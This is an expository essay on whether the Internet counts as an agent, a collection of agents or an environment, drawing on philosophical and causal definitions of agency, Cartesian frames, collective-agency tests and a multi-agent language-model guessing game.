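# Is the Internet an Agent, a Collection of Agents, or an Environment for Agents?

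## The three descriptions and what each requires

The Internet is the worldwide set of separately owned computer networks that exchange data by shared protocols, which are published sets of rules for machines to follow. It began in the early 1970s as an attempt to link the ARPAnet, a research network of the US Defense Department, with radio and satellite networks, and it now reaches nearly every country. No company or government owns all of it, and no central office directs it. Even so, traffic moves to other routes when a cable breaks, and millions of machines share the same lines without jamming them for long.

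People who try to explain that order describe the Internet as a single agent, as a collection of agents that happen to share wires, or as an environment in which people, firms and programs act. An agent here is a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, and adjusts them to reach a goal.

Each description draws a different line between what the Internet does and what someone does using it, so the disagreement is not purely verbal, though it can look that way.

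### What the Internet consists of

The Internet's bottom layer consists of cables, radio links and routers, the machines that receive data and pass it on towards its destination. The data travels in packets, small bundles that each carry an address. The Internet also includes protocols, which are rules and so have no location, and operators, which are the companies, universities and government bodies that own the separate networks and decide which others to connect to. Services such as email run on top of all this.

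The Web, the set of linked pages and services that people mostly reach through a browser, is one use of the Internet. *What is the Internet, Anyway?* (Quarterman and Carl-Mitchell, 1996) listed it beside Gopher, a menu system for finding documents; FTP, a way to copy files; and TELNET, a way to log in to a distant computer. The Web has since taken over much of their work, so many people use "Web" and "Internet" interchangeably, but an e-mail can still cross the Internet without using the Web.

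Whether users are also part of the Internet is harder to settle. Krol and Hoffman (1993), in *FYI on "What is the Internet?"*, a memo for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that develops the network's standards, collected the definitions then in use. One identified the Internet with the networks that run its protocols, another with "a community of people who use and develop those networks", and another with the resources available through those networks. Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, later defined it as a collection of interconnected systems that the parties connected to it can use to communicate. Under this definition, people use the Internet but are not part of it.

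A system's behaviour is what crosses its boundary outward, so what counts as the Internet's behaviour depends on where we draw its boundary, even when the network traffic is the same. Suppose a woman in Oslo writes to a man in Lima. If the boundary includes only the machines, her message enters at Oslo and leaves at Lima, and the Internet's behaviour is delivery. If the boundary also includes the two people, the writing, delivery and reading are all internal events, like one part of a brain signalling to another. The Internet's behaviour would then have to be an effect on something further out, such as a shipment of timber or an election.

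The Internet's boundary is unclear in other places too. Some networks in 1993 ran other protocols and reached the Internet only through gateways that translated between protocols. Krol and Hoffman's answer to whether these networks were part of the Internet was "Maybe yes and maybe no." Quarterman and Carl-Mitchell described company networks behind firewalls, whose users can reach outside servers although nobody outside can reach theirs. Alvestrand counted such networks as part of the Internet, calling them the "edge Internet". Krol and Hoffman also proposed that a network belongs if it accepts the common rules, connects, and considers itself a member, and that it can be expelled if it does damage.

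### The three descriptions, stated exactly

If the Internet is an agent, then a single boundary encloses all of it, it originates actions, and it adjusts them towards a goal of its own. The weaker version of this claim is that the Internet is a collective agent, which means only that treating it as one agent with one goal predicts its joint behaviour well. The stronger version is that it is what philosophers call a "group agent", an organised group with its own beliefs and aims, and with procedures for forming and acting on them. The usual example is a company with a board.

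The Internet is a collection of agents only if each member is itself an agent, the members interact, and the whole has no goal of its own. Anyone who holds this view has to specify the members, which could be users, operators, routers or programs, and different lists give quite different theories.

An environment is everything outside an agent's boundary that the agent senses and acts on, so calling the Internet an environment requires specifying the agent. The Internet may be an environment for a shopper, or for a program that reads Web pages, in which case that shopper or program is not part of the environment. An environment may also contain other agents, as a street does for a pedestrian.

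The three descriptions are therefore more compatible than they seem. A landlord is an agent and also part of a tenant's surroundings. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) notes that an organised group can consist of agents and be capable of agency in its own right. The conflict is between calling the Internet one agent, which requires that some goal belong to the whole, and calling it a mere collection, which requires that none does. These two descriptions can't both be right if they use the same boundary for the Internet and the same standard for what counts as a goal.

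### Four conditions and a thermostat

The definition of an agent above condenses an account in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* by Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), who work on reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns to reach a goal by acting and receiving rewards. They name four conditions: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions in light of that goal.

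On a plain reading of the conditions, a wall thermostat set to 20 degrees is an agent, though most people find that conclusion a little awkward. Its casing is its boundary, the room's temperature is its input, and a signal to the boiler is its output. Its own mechanism closes the switch. Its goal is a room at 20 degrees, and it adapts by turning the heat on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm.

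The conditions come from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which has three; Abel and colleagues split the last one in two. The original conditions are more demanding. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as a living cell does, so a boundary drawn by an observer isn't enough. A system can also be the source of an action without supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings, and Barandiaran and colleagues want gliding to count as something the bird does. *Defining Agency* defines an agent in full as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because keeping a room warm does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence.

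### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. Dennett applied this stance even to the thermostat, predicting that it will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room is warm enough. He held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

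The intentional stance works on too many things. Dennett reported an electrician's advice that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. A lectern also behaves as if it wants to stay where it is. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett responded by requiring that the stance be necessary for good prediction. This excludes the lectern, because physics predicts its behavior equally well.

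The repair raises another worry, because Martians clever enough to predict human beings from physics alone would not need the intentional stance, and humans would then seem to be believers only to observers with limited minds. Dennett replied, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that the Martians would still miss something objective, the patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe. He therefore counted belief as a perfectly objective phenomenon, although an observer can discern it only by adopting that stance.

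By this test, the Internet is like the alarm clock if crediting the whole network with a goal doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict just as easily by reading the protocols as designs.

### Why each condition depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the thermostat. They argue, condition by condition, that nobody can say whether a system has agency until somebody has fixed a frame, which specifies where the boundary lies, which variables count, and what counts as a goal or as adaptation.

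The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in different places. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick belongs to the person or to the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, someone studying a learning program that uses a neural network can put all the network's layers inside the agent, or only the last few, and this choice can change important quantities, such as the best policy for the program to follow. If the boundary around a thermostat is widened to include the householder, turning the dial becomes something the system does instead of an input to it.

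To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. But the result of the causal test they rely on, which Kenton and others published in 2023, depends on which variables are included. If a model of the thermostat contains only room temperature and boiler signal, the temperature determines the signal, and the thermostat seems to be acted on from outside. If the model also includes the dial setting and the wiring, the boiler's response depends on something inside the thermostat's casing.

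Goals are harder to attribute, because any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. Suppose that an observer tries to infer from a system's behaviour the reward function it is maximising, meaning the rule that gives each outcome a number. If the rule gives every outcome zero, every course of action earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so the zero rule fits whatever the system does. Watching longer does not help. Interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a system made to see how the other parts respond, can help. So can an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness, but the observer has to supply it because the behaviour doesn't provide it.

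Whether the thermostat looks adaptive also depends on what we examine. Its output changes whenever the room crosses 20 degrees, but its rule, "cold, on; warm, off", never changes. Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who pointed out in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

The same four choices arise for the Internet, and reasonable people could make each of them either way:

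| Condition | A choice that favours one agent | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Machines, operators and users all lie inside | Each operator's network has its own boundary, and the Internet is a list of neighbours |
| Source of action | The variables include operators' policies, so a change of route starts inside | The variables include only links and packets, so all traffic traces back to people outside |
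| Goal | Delivering packets counts as a goal if the assumption predicts well | A goal counts only if the whole has some procedure for adopting it |
| Adaptation | Any change of route after a cable break counts | Only a change in the protocols counts, and people make those changes |

### The objection that agency then belongs to the perspective

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) dismiss this view in a footnote. They say that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of the perspective and not an objective feature of the system. McGann (2014) had already asked in *Situated Agency* whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or merely something people ascribe to them.

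Kagan and colleagues propose replacing frames with an intrinsic measure that sorts systems by how they process information. A Class I system passes on its input without changing the input's kind, so one could recover the input from the output if there were no noise. A Class II system transforms its input irreversibly by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes with the system's own history, and only these systems are candidates for agency. They put the thermostat in Class I and conclude that it merely reacts.

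The proposal is serious, but its classifications still depend on how we frame the system. By the paper's own definitions, an on/off thermostat seems to belong in Class II. The signal "on" reveals only that the room is below 20 degrees, so nobody could recover the exact temperature from it, and Kagan and colleagues list thresholding among the Class II transformations. Yet they put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats", which are also on/off controllers, in Class II. This slip doesn't change their verdict on the thermostat, since neither class qualifies. The line between Class II and Class III is the bigger problem. If a system's rule changes with experience, we can count the rule's settings as part of the system's internal state. The system then has one fixed rule operating on a larger state, so it drops a class with no physical change. A defender could answer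 that some ways of dividing state from rule match the mechanism better than others. In a brain, for instance, connections change slowly while signals pass quickly. That seems right, but it is a reason to prefer one frame over another, so the classification still depends on the choice of frame.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a different argument against boundaries drawn by observers. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If every agent were like that, each would need another agent to pick it out, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must mark themselves off, but not that all must, because the regress can stop at living things, which then draw the boundaries of thermostats and companies. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) defends the stronger position that self-sustaining systems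 far from equilibrium ground a distinct kind of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

The Internet is an awkward case for this argument. Under Krol and Hoffman's test of membership, a network joins by considering itself a member and can be expelled for doing damage. The people who run the networks therefore maintain the boundary, so it is not just a convenience for onlookers. If those people are parts of the Internet, then it helps mark itself off; otherwise, outsiders do this for the machines.

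In their footnote arguing for frames, Kagan and colleagues are too quick to infer "not objective" from "relative". A train's speed is relative to whatever one measures it against, but its speed relative to the platform is still objective. Similarly, once someone has fixed the boundary, the variables and the standards, whether the Internet meets the four conditions may be a matter of fact.

Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, but Abel and colleagues have no mathematical definition of a frame, and they acknowledge that they offer no formal proof of their main claim. They also leave open how to choose a frame, while calling the choices "arbitrary", which is a stronger word than "relative". Their supporting claims are weaker than their conclusion. They say that nearly all agents admit several boundaries, that in some cases the choice of variables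 makes an agent appear or vanish, and that many systems are adaptive by one standard and not by another. All of that could be true even if some systems counted as agents in every defensible frame, as a cat stalking a bird probably does. A more cautious reading of the argument is that a system's claim to agency is stronger the more defensible frames it counts as an agent in. On that reading, the Internet has a much weaker claim than the cat.

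Agency can also be treated as a matter of degree, which weakens the case for the yes-or-no answer that the four conditions suggest. Chai and Railton describe it as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representing the surroundings, planning, and learning from mistakes. A sponge larva that swims towards light and dodges threats ranks low on this profile, while a grain of sand in the same current has none of these capacities.

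### Cartesian frames

One part of a frame, the boundary, has an exact mathematical treatment. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed it in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) presents its core for philosophers. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the options open to the agent (a set A), whose columns are the states the environment may be in (a set E), and whose entries are the worlds that result from each combination. Formally, it consists of A, E and a function that assigns to each pair (a, e) a member of a set W of possible worlds. The environment may include other agents and their choices.

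Because the agent is just the set of rows, moving choices between the rows and the columns redraws its boundary. If the agent is a team, for example, each row is a joint action by all the players. Treating a single player as the agent makes each row that player's own action and moves the teammates' possible actions into the columns. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, call the player a multiplicative subagent of the team because the team's options are the combinations of its members' options.

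Two senders who share a line are enough to show what this does. In a given moment each may send or wait. If both send, the messages collide and neither gets through; if neither sends, the line stands idle. Treat the pair as one agent first. It has four options, and the environment contributes only a line in working order:

| Option of the pair | Resulting world |
|---|---|
| Both send | Collision |
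| Only the first sends | One message gets through |
| Only the second sends | One message gets through |
| Both wait | Idle line |

An agent can guarantee a result if at least one of its rows has that result in every column. The pair has two ways to guarantee that exactly one sender sends.

Now treat the first sender as the agent, and put the second in its environment:

| Option of the first sender | The second sends | The second waits |
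|---|---|---|
| Send | Collision | One message gets through |
| Wait | One message gets through | Idle line |

The first sender can wait, which guarantees that there is no collision, or send, which guarantees that the line is not idle, but neither row of its table guarantees both. The second sender's table is the same with the names exchanged, so only the pair together can guarantee both.

The tables describe the same physical situation. If x is the first sender's choice, y is the second's and z is the state of the line, both tables use the same function f(x, y, z) to give the resulting world. The pair's table groups these as (x, y) against z, while the first sender's table groups them as x against (y, z). This difference in grouping changes the answer to "what can the system do?"

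Even the number of options the pair has depends on the description. If the worlds record only how many messages got through and whether there was a collision, the two middle rows of the pair's table are the same. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as a single act, so the pair has three options. If the worlds also record who sent a message, the pair has four.

Suppose next that the senders adopt a protocol in which the first sends only in even-numbered seconds and the second only in odd ones. In an even second, the column "the second sends" disappears from the first sender's table. The row "send" then has a single entry, so the first sender can guarantee on its own that exactly one message goes through. The protocol gives each sender, in its own turn, a power that previously only the pair had, but there are still two boundaries and two sets of choices. An orderly line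 is therefore poor evidence that the pair is one agent, because two agents that keep to a timetable also produce one.

Writing down the pair's table isn't evidence that the pair chooses among its rows either, because a Cartesian frame assumes that whatever is put in the rows can choose freely among them. A table for a pair of dice would have thirty-six rows, and on paper the dice could guarantee a double six. The framework also doesn't yet account for how likely each column is or what the agent is trying to achieve; Garrabrant and colleagues list probability and utility as future work. To find out whether anything actually selects a row for two real senders, someone would have to interfere with one of them, for instance by delaying its messages, and see whether the other changes its own timing to keep exactly one message on the line.

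## Tests for whether many agents form one

Delaying one sender's messages to see whether the other changes its timing is a causal experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments like this to define agency. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Abel and colleagues rely on this causal test in their argument about frames.

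Kenton and colleagues compare a firm with a rock. The firm sets the price that earns it the most, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. To tell the rock from a plug that a plumber chose for the job, we need to know what would happen if the pipe were different, because both stop the water equally well.

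### Actions and the mechanisms behind them

In the smallest worked example in *Discovering Agents*, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it tries to go left.

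The mouse's action is its turn in a single trial. The mechanism behind that action is the mouse's rule for turning, here "go right". The slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese are also mechanisms, since they determine where a turn takes the mouse and whether it finds cheese there.

Shoving the mouse to the left once, or moving the cheese once without the mouse knowing, doesn't show whether the mouse is an agent, because it had no chance to take the change into account. The experimenter could instead change the setup permanently, so that the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, and repeat the trial until the mouse's habits settle. Going right would then succeed only 30 per cent of the time. If the mouse switches to going left, one mechanism has changed in response to another, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the sign of an agent.

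Further interventions can show what the mouse's response is for. If the cheese appears at random, regardless of which square the mouse reaches, then the mouse's footing no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its footing mattered only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse slide to a random square whichever way it turns. A mouse that is after cheese should then stop adjusting to where the cheese is, since no turn brings it closer. A system that kept adjusting when its actions had no effects would be responding to something, but not in order to bring about an outcome.

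The thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the boiler so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But its designers would have reversed the thermostat's signals if they had known the boiler would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They take the same view of most programs that learn from rewards. Once training stops, the finished program doesn't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects, but the training process would adapt by producing a different program.

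The result still depends on which variables the model contains, much as Abel and colleagues argue. If an investigator leaves out the cheese and records only where the mouse ends up, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. If the investigator leaves out the mouse's turn, the procedure labels the resulting position as a decision. Whether the procedure finds any agent can also depend on how finely the variables divide the system.

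Counting agents is harder than detecting them. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* groups decisions into agents by the outcomes they serve, so it counts two agents with the same goal as one. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a robot that assists a human. The human knows what she prefers, the robot has to infer it from what she does, and both aim at the same outcome. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong and leave fixing it to future work. This is a serious gap in a test for whether many agents form one, because agents can share a goal and still be separate.

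### One actor in place of many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent when a simpler model that replaces the group with one goal-directed actor correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. Unlike many philosophers of group action, they don't require the members to share intentions or to have any mental picture of one another, so a school of fish that evades a predator could qualify.

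The first example is the actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic scores each available action by predicting the reward it will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest score. The actor's goal is a high score, and the critic's goal is accuracy, which it can achieve just as well when rewards are low. Neither part has the goal of obtaining reward, yet the program as a whole seems to pursue it.

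Suppose action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. A reward follows the good state with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic scores action 0 at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 and action 1 at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, so the actor takes action 1. A single actor that maximised reward directly would compare the same two numbers and make the same choice. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor in both models switches to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these probabilities. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn the one-agent version beside the two-agent version, but gave no argument that it was legitimate.

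In general, the test requires an investigator to specify three translations from the detailed model of the group to the simple one: which parts of the group correspond to which variables in the simple model, how the values of those parts translate, and how interventions on them translate. The simple model passes if intervening on the group and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the simple model. Formally, let V and V* be the variables of the detailed and simple models, y an intervention on the group, ω(y) its translation, and τ the translation of outcomes. The distribution of τ(V) under y must equal the distribution of V* under ω(y). The distributions must also match when nobody intervenes.

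Some interventions have no translation. For example, the single-actor model has no critic, so it can't represent an engineer freezing the critic's scores at 0.26 and 0.66. If the engineer did this and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep taking action 1, and the single-actor model would predict the wrong action. The definition covers only interventions that have a translation, so this error doesn't count against the model. A group is therefore a collective agent relative to a list of interventions, and a shorter list is easier to satisfy.

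The one-actor model can fail even when the members want the same thing. Suppose two network operators each choose between an old protocol and a new one, and both care only about the joint result, which is worth 2 if both adopt the new protocol, 1 if both keep the old one, and 0 if they differ. These payoffs come from an abstract example in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Both operators adopting the new protocol is an equilibrium, but so is both keeping the old one, because an operator that switched alone would reduce the result from 1 to 0. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new protocol. The one-actor model therefore predicts only that outcome, but the pair could also stay with the old protocol, so the pair fails the test.

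The same pair passes the test if each operator chooses assuming the other will make its best reply to that choice, because both then adopt the new protocol. Whether the members count as one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about one another, even if their goal stays the same.

### Goals that fit everything

Jørgensen and colleagues start from a definition in which an agent is anything whose policy is always a best response for some utility function. A utility function, like a reward function, gives each outcome a number to be maximised. A constant utility function fits any behaviour, as does Abel and colleagues' all-zero reward rule, so a rock and the Internet both count as agents under this definition. Describing a rock this way never leads to a false prediction because it makes no predictions about what the rock will do.

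They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose rule differs between at least two contexts, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. For the rule to differ, the same input must lead to a different action in the two contexts, or to the same actions with different probabilities. The rock fails this condition, and so does an ordinary thermostat, whose rule never changes.

This excludes things that never respond, but it doesn't quite rule out the constant utility function. Suppose a thermostat has a wooden dial that swells in damp climates, so that it switches on at 18 degrees by the sea and at 20 degrees inland. Its rule differs between contexts, and every rule is a best response for a constant utility function, so on a literal reading of the definition the thermostat is a non-trivial agent. A check proposed by Kenton and colleagues would exclude it. If someone disconnects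 the boiler, so that the switch no longer affects anything, the dial will still swell, which shows that it wasn't responding for the sake of the room's temperature. A test for collective agents probably needs both conditions.

### Why fixed parts don't add up to an agent

The non-trivial condition allows Jørgensen and colleagues to prove that certain groups are not agents. Their Proposition 16 applies when a one-actor model of a group passes the test in a strong form, in which every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the real parts. It has two further conditions:

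- The translation of the actor's inputs loses no information, so two different inputs to the parts never become the same input to the actor.
- Every part that makes up the actor has an independent mechanism, meaning a rule that stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

Under these conditions, the single actor is not a non-trivial agent.

Because the simple model passes the strong form of the test, some intervention on the real parts produces each of its contexts. The parts inside the actor keep the same rules under all these interventions, so together they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The translation to the simple model loses no information about the inputs, so the single actor also responds to the same inputs in the same way in every context. Its rule therefore never changes, so it cannot be a non-trivial agent, whose rule must change at least once.

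The result can fail without the condition on inputs. Suppose a router always sends video down one line and email down another, but an observer's model records only that a packet arrived. When traffic shifts from mostly video to mostly email, the router seems to have changed its preference between the lines. Its rule has not changed, and it appears to adapt only because the model treats video and email as the same input.

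Proposition 16 gives some reason to doubt that the Internet's machines, without people, form an agent. If every router's program is a fixed rule, and the one-actor model keeps track of everything the routers receive, then the machines together are at most a trivial agent. But a router also keeps a table of routes, which changes as neighbouring routers send updates. The proposition can apply if we count the table as an input to a fixed program, but not if we count it as part of the router's rule, because the rule then responds to context. Kagan and colleagues' classes also have this weakness of depending on how we describe the system.

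The proposition also gives only a necessary condition. Parts that respond to context may or may not make up an agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues don't yet have a general theory of when they do.

### The same citizens under three voting procedures

To see how the test works on a larger group, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, with populations from 99 to 412. Each country sets its pollution level by a vote. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the world's total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens therefore gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. An intervention lowers a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and the simulation then computes the Nash equilibrium with every citizen as a player.

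The simple model has five players instead of 1,000. Each country has a utility of the same shape, Aq − Bq² − DQ², and in equilibrium it chooses q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q. To test this model, the investigators trained a neural network to convert a thousand small changes in citizens' preferences into five changes in countries' goals. They trained it on 1,000 sample interventions and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention. The table gives the average error for each procedure, added up over the five countries.

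| Voting procedure | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves procedure, citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments gives them an incentive to report honestly. The country picks the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. A sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so each country maximises a utility function of the kind that the simple model assumes. The high score is therefore expected, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect estimates. Jørgensen and colleagues call the procedure unrealistic and use it as a simple reference case.

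The median result is more informative, because taking the median doesn't guarantee that a country maximises anything of that form. The result probably holds because preferences shift gradually. A tax that makes many citizens want slightly less pollution also lowers the median vote slightly, so the country responds much as a single person would if their tastes changed slightly.

The random dictator procedure draws one citizen from each country and follows that person's preferences. The same intervention can lead to quite different pollution levels depending on the draw, and the neural network has no information about who was drawn. This version did worse than the baseline even though Jørgensen and colleagues supplied it with an average of the citizens' own parameters, where the other versions had to estimate a value.

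On any single draw, a country with a random dictator acts like an agent. It fits the model perfectly because it has its dictator's utility function, which has the required shape. But it has no single goal that persists from draw to draw. A model that assigned each country a goal by lottery could perhaps reproduce the spread of outcomes, but it would describe many possible agents that take turns.

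The population was the same in all three versions. Whether it behaves as one agent therefore depends on the procedure that combines its members' choices, as well as on who the members are and what they prefer. On the Internet, protocols and contracts between operators do some of this combining, so we can't tell from a list of participants whether the whole has a goal.

Random dictators also do badly in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026), though for a different reason. The paper represents an agent as a probability distribution that is high for the outcomes it favours, and tests whether every member of a group gains from a pooled distribution. A weighted average of the members' distributions amounts to choosing a dictator at random. If a member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that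 outcome, the paper proves that no such average can make one member better off without making another worse off. Multiplying the distributions together, with each raised to a power that reflects its weight, can benefit everyone when there are at least three possible outcomes.

Their criterion is whether members benefit from belonging to the group, while Jørgensen and colleagues use whether the group can be predicted as one actor. A country under the same dictator year after year would be highly predictable in this way, even if most of its citizens were worse off for belonging to it.

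### Looking for a group in the record of a game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops tests that need only records of what each member of a group did, not a model of anyone's goals. It tries them on language models playing a guessing game. Ten copies of a model each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether their sum was too high or too low. They don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are.

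Players who all reason alike get stuck. If ten players are trying to make their numbers add up to 123 and everybody says 12, the sum is 120. If everybody then says 13, the sum is 130, and the group can alternate between the two forever. To reach 123, some players have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the models got the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each model also got a character to play, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third condition, the models had characters and were also told to think about what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

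The analysis uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Synergy is information that several quantities provide together but none provides alone. If a lamp lights only when two coins land differently, seeing one coin doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is lit, but seeing both lets us predict it with certainty. For each pair of players, Riedl measured how much synergy their current guesses had in predicting the pair's next guesses.

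Another measure compares the whole group with its parts. Let V be the group's error (its sum minus the target) and let X₁ to X₁₀ be the players' individual guesses, adjusted for an equal share of the target. The measure is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where I is mutual information and t is the round. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. The measure is crude, because information that all ten players carry gets subtracted ten times, so S can be negative even when there is synergy. Riedl also recomputed the measures on shuffled records, in which guesses had changed players or moved in time, to see what values would arise without coordination.

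Synergy appeared in all three conditions, but the evidence comes mostly from pooling the groups. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups showed synergy that was significant at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. On the pair measure, 37 per cent of the plain groups and 44 per cent of the persona groups showed significant synergy, but only 18 per cent of the groups told to think about others did.

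Another measure was how well three players' guesses together predict the group's next error. It was clearly positive in the third condition and indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions. Differences between players, such as a tendency to guess higher or lower than the rest, were also most common in the third condition. Riedl concludes that these groups had complementary roles directed at the goal. However, three players' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the coordination didn't depend on any complicated three-way pattern.

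This is weaker evidence for a group with its own goal than it may seem, because the instruction in the third condition told each player to complement the group. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can produce complementary behaviour, but not that such behaviour arises unprompted. Success rates also did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl did find that groups succeeded more often when high synergy in the first ten rounds was combined with high redundancy, meaning that players carried the same information, but neither predicted success alone.

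Some failures came from treating the other players as a fixed part of the environment. Riedl repeated the game with other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, whose reasoning often repeated itself. When told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it would conclude that the feedback was contradictory and go back to the instructions, although a change in the other players' guesses would have explained the feedback.

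Riedl assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions caused the differences between the conditions. But the measures of structure inside a group rely only on the order of events, and Riedl doesn't claim that they reveal causes. They also don't test whether a single actor would have behaved in the same way. Under the game's rules, a single player who controlled all ten numbers could choose any sum from 0 to 500 and, by halving the range each time, would find the target in at most nine rounds. Only about a fifth of the groups in the third condition had finished before the tenth round. Even the best-coordinated groups therefore didn't behave much like one competent player, though a model of a less competent single player might fit them better. Applying Jørgensen and colleagues' test properly would require, for example, changing the target during a game and checking whether such a model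 predicted the group's next sums.

### What the tests would require of the Internet

To use the definition in *Discovering Agents*, an experimenter must know how to measure and set every variable and mechanism in the model. The basic procedure changes one variable at a time while holding all the others fixed. This is manageable for a mouse on three squares, but for the Internet an experimenter would have to freeze the policies of every operator but one, change something that might matter to that operator, wait to see whether its policy changed, and repeat this for every other operator.

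Nobody can run that experiment. Each owner can change the settings of its own network but not those of its neighbours. A government can give orders only within its jurisdiction, and the IETF can publish a new protocol but can't make operators adopt it. Even somebody with authority over every network would have no second Internet to leave unchanged for comparison, and would probably need to use the Internet to run the experiment.

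Kenton and colleagues also allow thought experiments, which take less work. To test the whole Internet, we have to change what its actions do to the world outside it. If the boundary encloses only the machines, their action is to deliver packets. If every screen and speaker in the world went dead, delivered packets would no longer make any difference to anyone, but the routers would presumably carry on as before, like the thermostat connected to a boiler that cools. If the boundary also encloses the operators, the system would adapt, since they would soon look for the fault or switch equipment off to save money. But this wouldn't show whether the Internet had adapted as one agent or thousands of operators had each adapted separately.

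Jørgensen and colleagues' test is less demanding because it needs only the interventions that an investigator has chosen to translate. An investigator could list changes people can make, such as adding a cable or raising the price of a link, and propose a goal for the whole, such as minimizing total delay. The one-actor model would then have to predict, better than a simple baseline, how traffic responds to changes not used to build the model. Success would support the claim that the Internet is a collective agent, but only for the listed changes. Accidents such as broken cables could supply more cases, but they don't happen at random, and several things often change at once.

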